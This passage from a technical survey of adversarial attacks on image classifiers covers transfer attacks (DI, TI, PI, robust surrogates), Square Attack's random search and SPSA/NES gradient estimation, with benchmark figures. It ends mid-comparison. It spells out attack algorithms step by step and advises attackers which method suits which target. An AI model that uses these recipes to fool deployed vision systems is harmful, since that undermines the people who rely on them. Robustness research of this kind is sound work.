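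Zhao's group also measured how visible the noise was at ε = 16. On LPIPS, which estimates perceived difference and is lower for less visible noise, the PGD baseline scored 0.175, DI 0.176 and MI-FGSM 0.290. By this measure, momentum makes the noise much easier to see, while diverse inputs hardly affect its visibility. The order changes under FID, which compares whole sets of images, with PGD at 33.8, MI-FGSM at 47.6 and DI at 66.1. Attacks with the same ε can therefore differ in how visible they are, and which is stealthier can depend on the measure.

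### When translation invariance helps

Later tests used two versions of TI. Zhao's and Li's groups shifted the input itself, while Wang's group smoothed the gradient, as the original paper recommended. The results suggest that smoothing is a poor substitute for shifting on normally trained targets. Li's group found shifting more effective, and in the equal-copy test by Zhao's group, shifting reached 96.9% on DenseNet-121, almost as high as DI.

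In the 2026 benchmark, adding smoothing to MI-FGSM raised success by 19.0 points against DiffPure, 7.5 against HGD and 5.1 against randomised smoothing. It lowered success by 9.1 points on Swin and 6.0 on PiT, both transformers, and by 6.5 on the convolutional MobileNet-v2. Success on the other targets changed by three points or less.

*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) describes TI as especially effective against adversarially trained models. This fits the early experiments on ensemble adversarially trained networks, but TI's smoothing added only 1.1 points on the adversarially trained network in the 2026 benchmark.

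Smoothing is therefore worth trying against a target that is expected to clean its inputs. Shifting the input is the better choice against an ordinary classifier, especially a transformer, if there is time to compute the extra gradients.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

If attacks transfer poorly because they overfit the surrogate, adding surrogates should help, even when none of them resembles the target. In the 2026 benchmark, MI-FGSM averaged 22.8% on the four transformers with ResNet-50 as its surrogate. The ordinary ensemble attack averaged 54.4% with four convolutional networks and no transformers as surrogates.

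The iteration tests also fit this explanation. As iterations increase, momentum attacks eventually get worse, while attacks with diverse inputs, which vary the image at every step, keep improving for longer.

Zhao and colleagues tried to measure this variety by recording how much each transformation changed the surrogate's score for its top prediction. The average change was 0.23 for DI, 0.0017 for shifting, 0.00039 for scaling, 0.000091 for VT's noise and −0.035 for Admix. They use these differences to explain why DI transfers best and Admix worst. But these averages are only loosely related to transfer success. DI's average is more than a hundred times that of shifting, yet its success rate on DenseNet-121 is only about two points higher, and VT does better than scaling despite a lower average.

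Steadier steps may explain part of what researchers attribute to less overfitting. *Global Momentum Initialization* reports that gradient directions are least consistent early in an attack, with the cosine similarity between the first and third gradients nearly 0.3 lower than between the eighth and tenth. The paper's method builds up momentum by taking several large trial steps before the attack begins. It averaged 44.7% in the 2026 benchmark, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM. As with MI-FGSM, the gain may come from a larger total change to the image rather than less overfitting.

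### Flat maxima

A more specific version of the overfitting account is that adversarial images transfer better from a broad region of high loss than from a sharp peak. Suppose the surrogate's loss has a peak one unit wide and a plateau six units wide, and the target's loss has the same shape but is shifted two units to one side. An image at the centre of the surrogate's peak misses the target's peak, while an image at the centre of the surrogate's plateau is still on the target's plateau and so transfers.

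An attack called reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) searches for such plateaus by solving

max over x′ of [ min over n of J(x′ + n, y) ]

where n is a small extra change. The inner step finds the change that weakens the attack most, and the outer step looks for an image that keeps a high loss even then.

Wang and colleagues conclude that flatter regions tend to improve transfer. The best gradient-based attack in their tests, MEF, searches for flat regions and averages 77.5%. PGN, which estimates how the gradient changes, averages 70.6%, and RAP averages 53.6%. But GNP, which also favours flat regions by penalising steep gradients, reaches only 43.6%, about five points more than MI-FGSM.

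The successful methods also compute gradients at several nearby points, which may help for reasons other than flatness. GRA averages such gradients without explicitly seeking flatness and still reaches 67.9%. Simple averaging also did better than the more elaborate method in Li's test of VT, which is a reason for caution. But averaging over neighbours favours broad regions of high loss over narrow ones, so the two explanations partly overlap. A good test would vary flatness while keeping the number of gradients fixed, which the benchmark did not do.

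### Shared low-frequency features

Smooth noise may transfer better because models share a weakness to broad patterns, or because defences fail to remove it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, see high-frequency noise as a sign that an attack has overfitted its surrogate. They avoid such noise by altering the internal representation of a diffusion model, whose denoising steps remove much of the fine detail.

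In the 2026 benchmark, their attack fooled VGG-16, a convolutional network, on 51.3% of images, compared with 57.9% for MI-FGSM. It did better than MI-FGSM on Swin (47.1% compared with 28.1%) and against DiffPure (34.3% compared with 13.3%). This pattern suggests that coarser changes transfer better to targets that are less similar to the surrogate. But smoothness is only one possible cause, because the original attack sets no limit on individual pixel changes and is also designed to fool the diffusion model, which acts as a second surrogate.

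MFI offers more direct evidence. It mixes high-frequency detail from other images into the input, so the attack cannot rely on the original fine detail. It averages 67.8% and fools DiffPure on 46.5% of images, second only to OPS among the transformation attacks.

The strongest objection is that smoothing does not help on ordinary targets. TI lowers success on most of the transformers, and Sharma's group had earlier found that low-frequency noise has no advantage when attacks transfer between normally trained convolutional networks. If broad features were a weakness of all classifiers, smooth noise should have transferred better in those tests too.

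Zhao and colleagues instead emphasise how each defence learned to clean images. NRP trained on broad, structured noise, while DiffPure works with random noise full of fine detail. CDA, an attack that uses a network to generate broad noise, succeeded on 3.9% of images against NRP but 62.0% against DiffPure. In their view, smooth noise works against DiffPure because DiffPure is poor at removing it.

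That explanation fits TI's 19-point gain against DiffPure and its slight loss against NRP. But the 2026 benchmark did not reproduce the earlier CDA results. In that benchmark, the same attack reached 70.8% against NRP and 32.5% against DiffPure. The two groups may have used differently trained versions of the attack. Until someone accounts for the gap, CDA is weak evidence for or against the explanation.

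### Overlapping attention regions

The papers on TI and PI attribute better transfer to noise that depends less on the image regions the surrogate relies on. Attacks that target these regions directly have had mixed results. LPM learns a mask that hides regions peculiar to the surrogate, but it averages 39.7%, against 38.3% for MI-FGSM. ATA is designed to change the surrogate's attention map, and it transfers hardly better than I-FGSM. BSR, which is designed to make attention maps more consistent between models, does much better, at 74.0%. But it also averages over many rearrangements of the image, and that alone could explain its success.

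Attacks on important internal features do not test the attention account any more clearly. FIA, which weights features by their importance to the surrogate's decision, fooled ViT on 61.8% of images in the tests by Zhao's group, compared with 36.9% for DI. In TA-Bench, FIA improved on I-FGSM but made the best combination of techniques worse when added to it. The attention account remains plausible for individual images, but these results do not establish it as the main reason attacks transfer.

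### Similarity, and slightly robust surrogates

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) finds that transfer depends on the surrogate model, the data used to train it and the attack algorithm. Suya and colleagues treat the similarity between surrogate and target as central, particularly in where their decision boundaries lie. But the surrogate that behaves most like the target is not always the best one.

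Zhao's group compared modified versions of ResNet-50 as surrogates for attacking DenseNet-121. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much each surrogate's outputs differed from the target's. The original ResNet-50 had a divergence of 14.8 and a success rate of 79.6%. IAA, which adjusts the surrogate's activation functions and skip connections, raised the divergence to 22.4 and the success rate to 99.5%. The modified surrogate classified only 34.9% of the clean images correctly, so a surrogate evidently doesn't have to predict well to provide good gradients for a transfer attack.

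Adversarial training can also produce a better surrogate, provided there is not too much of it. Zhao and colleagues compared a slightly robust ResNet-50, trained against changes with an ℓ₂ norm of 0.1, with a strongly robust one, trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8. The results at ε = 16 were:

| Surrogate | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | ViT | DiffPure | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
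| Normally trained | 79.6% | 43.6% | 21.2% | 13.1% | 22.1% |
| Slightly robust | 99.1% | 89.2% | 63.1% | 43.8% | 24.8% |
| Strongly robust | 77.7% | 81.1% | 73.3% | 69.4% | 62.0% |

A slightly robust surrogate works best against the convolutional targets, but a strongly robust one works better against ViT, DiffPure and the adversarially trained network, the target most similar to it. One explanation is that robust training stops a model from relying on fragile details, so its gradients point to changes that affect more models. Too much robust training produces a model that uses different features from an ordinary classifier.

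Transfer success also depends on the perturbation budget. At ε = 8, the success rate on DenseNet-121 fell to 22.7% for attacks crafted on the strongly robust surrogate, but was still 92.9% for those crafted on the slightly robust one. The strongly robust model had been trained to resist perturbations of exactly that size, so the attacks could hardly fool even the surrogate.

A robust surrogate does not always combine well with a strong attack. In TA-Bench, using one raised I-FGSM's success rate from 12.2% to 52.5% but lowered the best combination's from 64.3% to 57.0%. *The Scissors Effect* and Gao and colleagues report similar reversals. If robust training has already removed most of the surrogate's peculiar details, transformations have less to correct and may only weaken the attack.

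### Between convolutional networks and transformers

Li and colleagues compared transfer in both directions with SGM, an attack that passes more of the gradient through the surrogate's skip connections, combined with their best set of techniques. The success rates were:

| Target | ResNet-50 as surrogate | ViT-B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (convolutional) | 97.3% | 71.7% |
| Inception-v3 (convolutional) | 92.1% | 63.6% |
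| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 52.3% | 76.7% |
| BEiT-B (transformer) | 63.2% | 84.4% |

Each surrogate's adversarial examples transfer better to models of its own type. But those made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B on 51.7% of images, while those made on ViT-B fooled ResNet-50 on 70.0%. The similarity between the two models is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain the gap alone. The target's weakness and the quality of the surrogate's gradients must also matter.

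In the 2026 benchmark, TGR, an attack designed for transformers, was run with ViT as the surrogate. It fooled the convolutional VGG-16 on 80.3% of images, but PiT, another transformer, on only 61.3%. VGG-16 seems to be an easy target for almost any attack.

Li and colleagues recommend transformers as surrogates, but whether transformers do better depends on the attack. With plain I-FGSM, ResNet-50 averaged 12.2% and ViT-B 9.7%. With the best combination, ViT-B averaged 67.3% and ResNet-50 64.3%. Training also matters, because ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture but performed quite differently as surrogates. An attacker who does not know the target's design would do better to use both kinds of network than to rely on the surrogate with the best average.

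### What the three methods have in common

DI, TI and PI all make the final image depend less on the surrogate's exact gradient at each pixel. At every step, DI changes which pixels line up with the surrogate's filters. TI blends each gradient entry with its neighbours. PI can override a pixel's own gradient with the excess noise from the pixels around it. This explains why all three help transfer when the surrogate is normally trained and its gradients contain a lot of detail specific to that model, and why DI and TI can hurt transfer when the surrogate is robust and its gradients contain less of that detail.

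This account does not explain the results on transformers. Transformers are the targets least like ResNet-50, so making the attack less dependent on ResNet-50's fine detail should help most there. DI helps, but smoothing lowers the average success of MI-FGSM from 22.8% to 18.5%. PI improves on I-FGSM by 7.5 points on transformers, compared with almost 35 on convolutional networks.

This is probably because the methods remove different things. DI weakens the parts of the gradient that change when the image is shifted or resized, so fine detail can survive if it stays consistent. TI and PI favour patches of similar noise, even when this loses detail that would have transferred. For example, on MobileNet-v2, adding DI to MI-FGSM raised its success rate from 53.4% to 66.2%, while adding TI lowered it to 46.9%.

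## Square Attack: random search with square patches

Square Attack needs only the target's class scores, whereas DI-FGSM, TI-FGSM and PI-FGSM need gradients from a surrogate model. *Square Attack* by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) introduced the method, which recolours a random square of the image, queries the target and keeps the change if it brings the target closer to a misclassification. This is a form of random search, an optimisation technique that dates from 1963. The attack is efficient because of how it chooses which random changes to try.

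### The algorithm

The attack measures progress by the margin between the true class y and the highest-scoring other class:

L(x′) = f_y(x′) − max f_k(x′), taking the maximum over all k ≠ y

Here f_k(x′) is the target's score for class k. The margin is positive while the target classifies the image correctly and negative once it makes a mistake. The ℓ∞ version runs as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, change each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random. Query the target and record the margin.
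2. Look up the current side length h and choose a random position for an h by h square.
3. For each colour channel, choose +ε or −ε at random and give every pixel in the square that change from its original value.
4. Clip the image to valid pixel values and query the target.
5. If the margin has shrunk, keep the square. Otherwise, restore the previous image.
6. Stop if the target misclassifies the image or the queries run out. Otherwise, return to step 2.

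The main experiments use ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 12.75 on the scale from 0 to 255. A red value of 120 therefore starts at either 107.25 or 132.75, and each later square that covers the pixel sets it to one of those values. The attack uses no values in between because successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually use the full budget at almost every pixel.

Suppose the true class scores 6.0 and the runner-up 4.5, a margin of 1.5. A square that changes the scores to 5.8 and 4.6 cuts the margin to 1.2, so the attack keeps it. If the next square changes them to 5.0 and 3.7, the margin rises to 1.3 and the attack discards the square, even though the true class's score fell.

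The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. If p is the share of the image that a square covers and w is the image's width in pixels, the side length is √(p·w²), rounded to the nearest whole number. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack halves p eight times. For a 224-pixel image and an initial p of 0.05, this gives:

| Halving after iteration | p | Side of the square |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 50 pixels |
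| 10 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 50 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 200 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 4,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 6,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 8,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

At the first size there are 175 × 175 positions and eight colour combinations, or 245,000 possible squares. The attack tries about ten of them before it moves on to smaller squares. Later squares can overwrite earlier ones, so a bad early choice is not permanent. SimBA, an older random-search attack, takes one direction at a time from a fixed set of perpendicular directions and adds or subtracts it, and no later step can undo an earlier one.

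The ℓ2 version has to work differently because all pixels share one budget. It starts with a 5 by 5 grid of tiles that together use the whole budget. Each update picks two random windows, removes the perturbation from one and uses the freed budget in the other. The new noise has two centres of opposite sign and weakens with distance from each. The total ℓ2 norm therefore stays at ε unless clipping to valid pixel values reduces it, in which case the next update can use the difference.

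### Why squares suit convolutional filters

Changing each pixel by at most ε can alter the output of a square filter in a convolutional network's first layer by at most ε times the sum of the filter's absolute weights. The change can reach this limit only if it covers the whole filter. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore look for the shape that, for a given number of pixels, fits the whole filter in the most positions, and they prove that it is a square or the nearest thing to one.

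A 3 by 3 filter fits entirely inside a 6 by 6 square at 16 positions. Other rectangles of the same 36-pixel area allow fewer positions: 14 for 4 by 9, 10 for 3 by 12 and none for 2 by 18.

This argument supports the shape of the updates but not their uniform colour. To reach the limit, the change at each pixel must match the sign of the filter's weight there, and most filters have weights of both signs. A filter whose weights sum to zero responds only to the edges of a uniform square.

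The argument for uniform colour is based on the gradient instead. Neighbouring entries of an image gradient often have the same sign. If the gradient is constant across an h by h square, the effects of a uniform change add up across all h² entries. If each entry's change has an independent random sign, most of the effects cancel and the remainder is proportional to h. For a square of side 50, the uniform change therefore has roughly 50 times the effect. Half of the uniform changes move the loss in the wrong direction, but the attack discards them.

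The researchers tested each choice separately on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a normally trained ResNet-50 as the target. Every variant fooled the network on every image, so the query counts are directly comparable:

| Pixels changed | Signs within a channel | Starting pattern | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Independent | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | Same | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
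| Square | Independent | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | Same | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | Same | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | Same | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | Same | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the changed pixels into a square saves the most queries. Giving them a uniform colour cuts the mean number of queries from 153 to 73 when they form a square, but helps only a little when they are scattered. Squares need fewer queries than rectangles, as expected from the filter argument, but the difference is fairly small.

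The stripes matter most for easy images, where they cut the median from 26 to 11. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes because they found convolutional networks particularly sensitive to them. The stripes are one pixel wide, so they vary as finely as possible from left to right, the opposite of the smooth noise that TI-FGSM produces. Smooth noise helps mainly against defended models, whereas the targets here were normally trained.

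### What the convergence result covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove a convergence result for random search. Let g be the function to minimise, T the number of steps and γ/√T the step size. Then

min E‖∇g(xₜ)‖₂ ≤ 2/(γC̃√T) · (g(x₀) − E g(x_T₊₁) + γ²CL/2)

L limits how fast the gradient can change, C limits the size of the updates, and C̃ measures how well a random update lines up with any given direction. The minimum on the left is over all steps. As T grows, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so the search comes arbitrarily close to a point where the gradient is zero.

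The result doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because the gradient can be zero where the target still classifies the image correctly. It also assumes a smooth function and no perturbation budget. Networks with ReLU activations, such as ResNet-50, are not smooth, and every attack in the experiments has a budget.

The proof also does not apply to the squares that the attack uses. Suppose the gradient alternates between +1 and −1 like a chessboard. Any uniform 2 by 2 square covers two entries of each sign, so its effects cancel. C̃ would then have to be zero, but the proof requires it to be nonzero. The assumption holds if every pixel in the square has its own random sign, but that variant needed 153 queries instead of 73. The theory therefore supports this slower variant, and the evidence for Square Attack itself is experimental.

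### Queries needed on ImageNet

In the main comparison, Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked three normally trained networks with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. The other attacks here are Bandits, which estimates the gradient from queries; SignHunter, which estimates only the gradient's signs; and DFO, which uses an evolutionary algorithm. The query counts include only successful attacks.

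| Attack | Inception-v3: failures | Mean | Median | ResNet-50: failures | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 218 | 1.4% | 727 | 136 |
| DFO | 2.3% | 424 | 20 | 1.2% | 417 | 20 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 | 0.1% | 129 | 39 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |

Square Attack has the fewest failures and the lowest mean query counts, although DFO has a slightly lower median on Inception-v3. The gap between Square Attack's mean and median shows that a few hard images take most of the queries. On VGG-16 the median is 1 query, so the random stripes alone fool that network on at least half of the images. Chance has little effect on these results, as ten runs on ResNet-50 with different random seeds gave a mean of 72 queries with a standard deviation of 2.

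A budget of ε = 0.05 leaves visible noise. At ε = 4/255, less than a third of that, the researchers describe the changes as imperceptible. On ResNet-50, the attack still failed on only 0.3% of images, but the mean number of queries rose to 652. On Inception-v3, it failed on 5.4% and needed 1,013 queries on average.

Targeted attacks need many more queries than untargeted ones. On Inception-v3, the targeted ℓ∞ version always produced the chosen label within 100,000 queries, averaging 4,584. It used a different loss from the untargeted attack because, with the original loss, the highest-scoring competitor to the chosen label kept changing and successive squares tended to cancel each other out. The targeted ℓ2 version failed on 33.5% of images, compared with 24.5% for Bandits.

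### Averages that leave out failures

Averaging the number of queries over only the images where an attack succeeds can make a weak attack look efficient. An attack that also succeeds on hard images has a higher mean than one that succeeds only on easy images, because hard images take more queries.

In the ℓ2 tests on Inception-v3, SimBA averaged 651 queries per successful attack and Square Attack averaged 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images that SimBA, Bandits and Square Attack all solved, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352. Square Attack also has the lower average when each failure is counted as the full 10,000 queries, at about 1,730 compared with about 3,970 for SimBA.

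*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) reports average queries both over successes and over all runs, and gives a more extreme case. On Inception-v3, an attack that could change only one pixel succeeded on 4.3% of images. It averaged 32 queries over its successes and 9,571 over all runs.

### Models that mask their gradients

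Square Attack never uses a gradient, so gradient masking does not affect it. Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrated this on a model trained on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The model had been adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes, and they attacked it with ℓ2 changes of up to 2.5. Its robust accuracy was:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 69.2% |
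| PGD, best of 10 starts | 51.3% |
| PGD, best of 100 starts | 36.0% |
| SignHunter | 94.9% |
| SimBA | 75.8% |
| Bandits | 32.4% |
| Square Attack, 1 run | 2.4% |

PGD has full access to the model but still greatly overestimates its robustness. The other query attacks also do badly, so black-box access alone is not enough. SignHunter fails because it searches only perturbations that change every pixel by the same magnitude, which uses an ℓ2 budget inefficiently.

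Square Attack also revealed the weakness of a published defence that averages a network's predictions over random points around the image. On ImageNet at ε = 8/255, the defended network's accuracy was 76.1% under PGD but 0.4% under Square Attack.

When gradients are informative, white-box attacks can do as well as Square Attack or slightly better. On a standard adversarially trained MNIST model under ℓ∞ changes, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.25%, and the best white-box attack reduced it to 88.13%. To get that close, Square Attack needed 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image. AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks for testing robustness, includes Square Attack alongside its white-box attacks.

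Square Attack depends on the model returning its true scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes the attack as very powerful and query-efficient, and proposes a defence that randomly rescales the scores a model returns. If a new square cuts the margin from 1.5 to 1.2 but the model multiplies its scores by 1.5 on that query, the attacker sees a margin of 1.8 and discards a useful change. The rescaling doesn't change the predicted label, so it doesn't affect users who need only the label.

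### Later attacks

Much of Square Attack's efficiency comes from hand-designed choices. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, replaced some of these with small neural networks. One network sets the size of the square based on the number of queries so far and how often recent squares have helped, and another chooses the colour. They trained these networks on a CIFAR-10 model with full access, then attacked other models without using their gradients. The learned version lowered robust accuracy by up to 5.6% more than the hand-designed schedules on CIFAR-10, and by up to 20% more on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

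This is compatible with the original paper's finding that the attack is insensitive to the initial p. With any starting value from 0.0125 to 0.4, the attack averaged fewer than 140 queries on ResNet-50. But that test varied only the first size, on one normally trained network that the attack always fooled. Yatsura and colleagues changed how the size evolves and also tested robust models with small query budgets, where a poor schedule does more harm.

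Superpixel Attack replaces the square patches with superpixels, which are compact groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It flips the noise in one superpixel and colour channel at a time. In *Superpixel Attack*, Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2025) compared the method with four earlier attacks on 19 ImageNet models, most of them robust, at ε = 4/255. With 1,000 queries, its success rate was on average 2.1 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier attack for each model.

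| Target | Parsimonious | Square Attack | Superpixel Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normally trained | 72.0% | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| ResNet-50, robust (Salman) | 47.0% | 46.7% | 50.2% |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | 31.0% | 30.4% | 32.6% |
| Swin-B | 30.9% | 30.4% | 32.6% |

These rates include images that the models misclassify without an attack. Parsimonious, an older attack that uses squares on a fixed grid, beat Square Attack on 16 of the 19 models, though always by less than one point. Square Attack clearly beat Parsimonious on the normally trained ResNet-50. So placing squares freely is a big advantage on ordinary networks, but not on robust ones at this budget.

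Other successors change the search method. The 2025 consensus-based optimisation attack keeps several candidate perturbations and moves them towards a weighted average of the best. With a fixed number of squares in preset colours, it failed on 20.9% of images for Inception-v3. Adding new random squares to each candidate cut failures to 1.2%, and successful attacks took 227 queries on average. Square Attack's simpler accept-or-reject search did slightly better in its original results, with 0.3% failures and an average of 197 queries per success.

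RIBA, from Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, learns from all its earlier queries. For each image it trains a small network to predict how well a perturbation will work, and uses those predictions to choose what to try next. On 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05, the results were:

| Attack | Inception-v3: success | Mean queries | Median | ViT-B/16: success | Mean queries | Median |
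|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 | 100% | 311 | 79 |

Square Attack remains ahead on both means, six years after its publication in 2020. RIBA does better on hard images, averaging 2,069 queries on the hardest 5% for Inception-v3, compared with 2,779 for Square Attack. Square Attack is therefore the better choice for an attacker limited to a few dozen queries on a convolutional network, while one who must succeed on a particular difficult image has reason to try RIBA.

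Square patches lose their advantage when the attack doesn't change pixels directly. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied six score-based attacks to the internal representation of a diffusion model, which then produced the altered image. With up to 720 queries per image, Square Attack reduced average accuracy across eleven models to 24.1%, while ZOsignSGD, which estimates the gradient by changing every value at once, reduced it to 12.1%. The filter argument is about blocks of pixels, so there is no strong reason to expect it to hold in this representation. These attacks also don't limit how much each pixel can change, so their success rates are not comparable with those at ε = 0.05.

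### Evidence on transformers

Square Attack came out before vision transformers and was designed around convolutional filters, but it also works on transformers. In tests by Krone and colleagues, it fooled ViT-B/16 on 99.9% of images, with a median of 102 queries, compared with 31 on Inception-v3. They attribute the higher query count to the attack's stripes, which suit convolutional networks.

SimBA's results support that explanation. SimBA doesn't start with stripes, and its median query count was lower on ViT-B/16 than on Inception-v3, so the transformer is not simply harder to attack. But SimBA also failed more often on the transformer, and its median excludes those failures. Running Square Attack on a transformer with and without the stripes would test the explanation directly. Square Attack's mean query count was slightly lower on ViT-B/16 than on Inception-v3, which suggests that it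 needs more queries for typical images on the transformer but that fewer images are very hard to attack.

The difference almost disappears among robustly trained models. In tests by Oe and colleagues with 1,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded 30.4% of the time on a ViT-B and 30.1% on a ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network from the same research group. The rates were 30.4% on Swin-B and 29.8% on another group's ConvNeXt-B.

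The choice of attack can also make transformers look more robust than they are. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) tested decision-based attacks and found that ResNet-50 and VGG-16 appeared less robust than the transformers under attacks designed for convolutional networks. Attacks designed for transformers succeeded against them much more often, and the paper concludes that transformers are not always more robust than convolutional networks.

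## SPSA: estimating the gradient from queries

SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) uses the target's scores to estimate the gradient, then takes the kind of step a white-box attack would. Square Attack instead tries a random change and keeps it if the margin shrinks. J. C. Spall published SPSA in 1992 as a general optimisation method, and Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues turned it into an attack on image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). They wanted to test whether defences that had resisted transfer attacks were really robust, not to imitate an outsider with few queries, and they found that most of those defences were not robust.

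### One iteration

SPSA minimises the same margin as Square Attack, the true class's score minus the highest other score. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats five steps:

1. Draw a random vector v with one entry for each pixel value, either +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Query the target with x + δv and x − δv, where δ is a small number.
3. Subtract the second margin from the first, divide by 2δ and multiply by v. This gives one estimate of the gradient.
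4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for n vectors and average the estimates.
5. Move the image a step in the opposite direction to the average, and clip it to the budget.

In symbols, with L for the margin:

ĝ = (1/n) · Σ [L(xₜ + δvᵢ) − L(xₜ − δvᵢ)] / (2δ) · vᵢ

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ − α · ĝ}

Uesato and colleagues pass ĝ to Adam, an optimiser that also uses earlier estimates and adjusts the step for each pixel value. Their attack stops after 100 iterations or once the margin falls below −5.

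A two-pixel image shows why the averaging works. Suppose the margin is 3a + b, where a and b are the pixel values. The true gradient is then (3, 1). With v = (1, 1), the margin changes by 3 + 1 = 4 for each unit of δ, so the estimate is (4, 4). With v = (1, −1), it changes by 3 − 1 = 2, so the estimate is (2, −2). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is the true gradient, (3, 1).

For two pixels, this saves no queries over changing one pixel at a time. But *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) points out that for a 299 by 299 colour image, the pixel-by-pixel method takes two queries for each of 268,203 values, or 536,406 queries for a single gradient. SPSA can take a step after any number of queries, though its gradient is less accurate.

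### The cost of dimension

How inaccurate is the gradient? If the margin is linear with gradient g, one vector v gives the estimate (g · v)v. Its entry for pixel value i is

gᵢ + vᵢ · Σ gⱼvⱼ, summing over all j ≠ i

The first term is the correct value. The second is noise from all the other pixel values, which averages to zero over many vectors but is large for any one of them. For n independent vectors and D pixel values, the noise makes the estimate longer than the true gradient by a factor of about √((n + D − 1)/n). The cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, is therefore about

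√(n / (n + D − 1))

With n = 256 random vectors, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is 0.28 for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, and 0.03 for a 299×299 colour image. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes about 1,000 vectors on CIFAR-10 and about 89,000 on the larger image.

An attack can still succeed with such poor estimates because their errors are independent. Over many steps, the movement along the true gradient adds up while the errors partly cancel. If the gradient stayed the same, 100 steps with 256 vectors each would be as good as one estimate from 25,600 vectors, which has a cosine of 0.30 with the true gradient on the 299-pixel image.

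With 256 vectors per step and two queries per vector, 100 steps require 2 × 256 × 100 = 51,200 queries per image. Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 vectors per step, so a full run could require 1.6 million queries, although many of their attacks finished within ten iterations.

On CIFAR-10, 256 vectors per step are enough against an undefended model, but against a robust one the attack keeps improving as the number rises. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, ran SPSA for up to 100 iterations on CIFAR-10 models with ε = 8. An ordinary model's accuracy fell to 0% with every setting they tried. An adversarially trained model gave these results, shown here with the cosine from the formula above:

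| Vectors per step | Cosine | Most queries per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.28 | 51,200 | 60.67% |
| 512 | 0.38 | 102,400 | 58.10% |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 204,800 | 55.82% |
| 2,048 | 0.63 | 409,600 | 54.37% |

PGD with 20 steps, which uses the exact gradient, cut the same model's accuracy to 50.03%. SPSA was still getting stronger at 2,048 vectors, so the 60.67% accuracy under SPSA depends as much on the attacker's query budget as on the model. Robust accuracy under SPSA is therefore hard to interpret without the number of vectors and iterations.

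### NES, the Gaussian version

Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas and colleagues had already used to attack classifiers, differs from SPSA mainly in drawing each entry of its random vectors from a Gaussian distribution instead of choosing +1 or −1. Like SPSA, it queries each vector together with its opposite. The attack then moves every pixel by a fixed amount according to the sign of the estimate, as I-FGSM does. On Inception-v3 with ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, it produced a randomly chosen target label on 99.2% of images. The median was 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to estimate one gradient pixel by pixel. Each step used only about 50 queries, which by the formula above gives a cosine of roughly 0.01, so the attack relied on many rough steps.

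Ilyas and colleagues also adapted NES to attackers who see less of the output. If the target returns only its top label and that label's score, the attack starts from a photograph of the desired class and moves it towards the original image while keeping the desired label on top. This version succeeded on 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries. If the target returns no scores, the attack adds small random noise to the image many times and uses how often the target still returns the desired label in place of the score. That version succeeded on 90% of images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

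SPSA and NES perform almost identically. Uesato and colleagues compared them with ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time, on 100 ImageNet images with ε = 2. They left out the shortcuts that ZOO normally uses on large images. The undefended ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 75% before the attacks and the following accuracy after up to 300 iterations:

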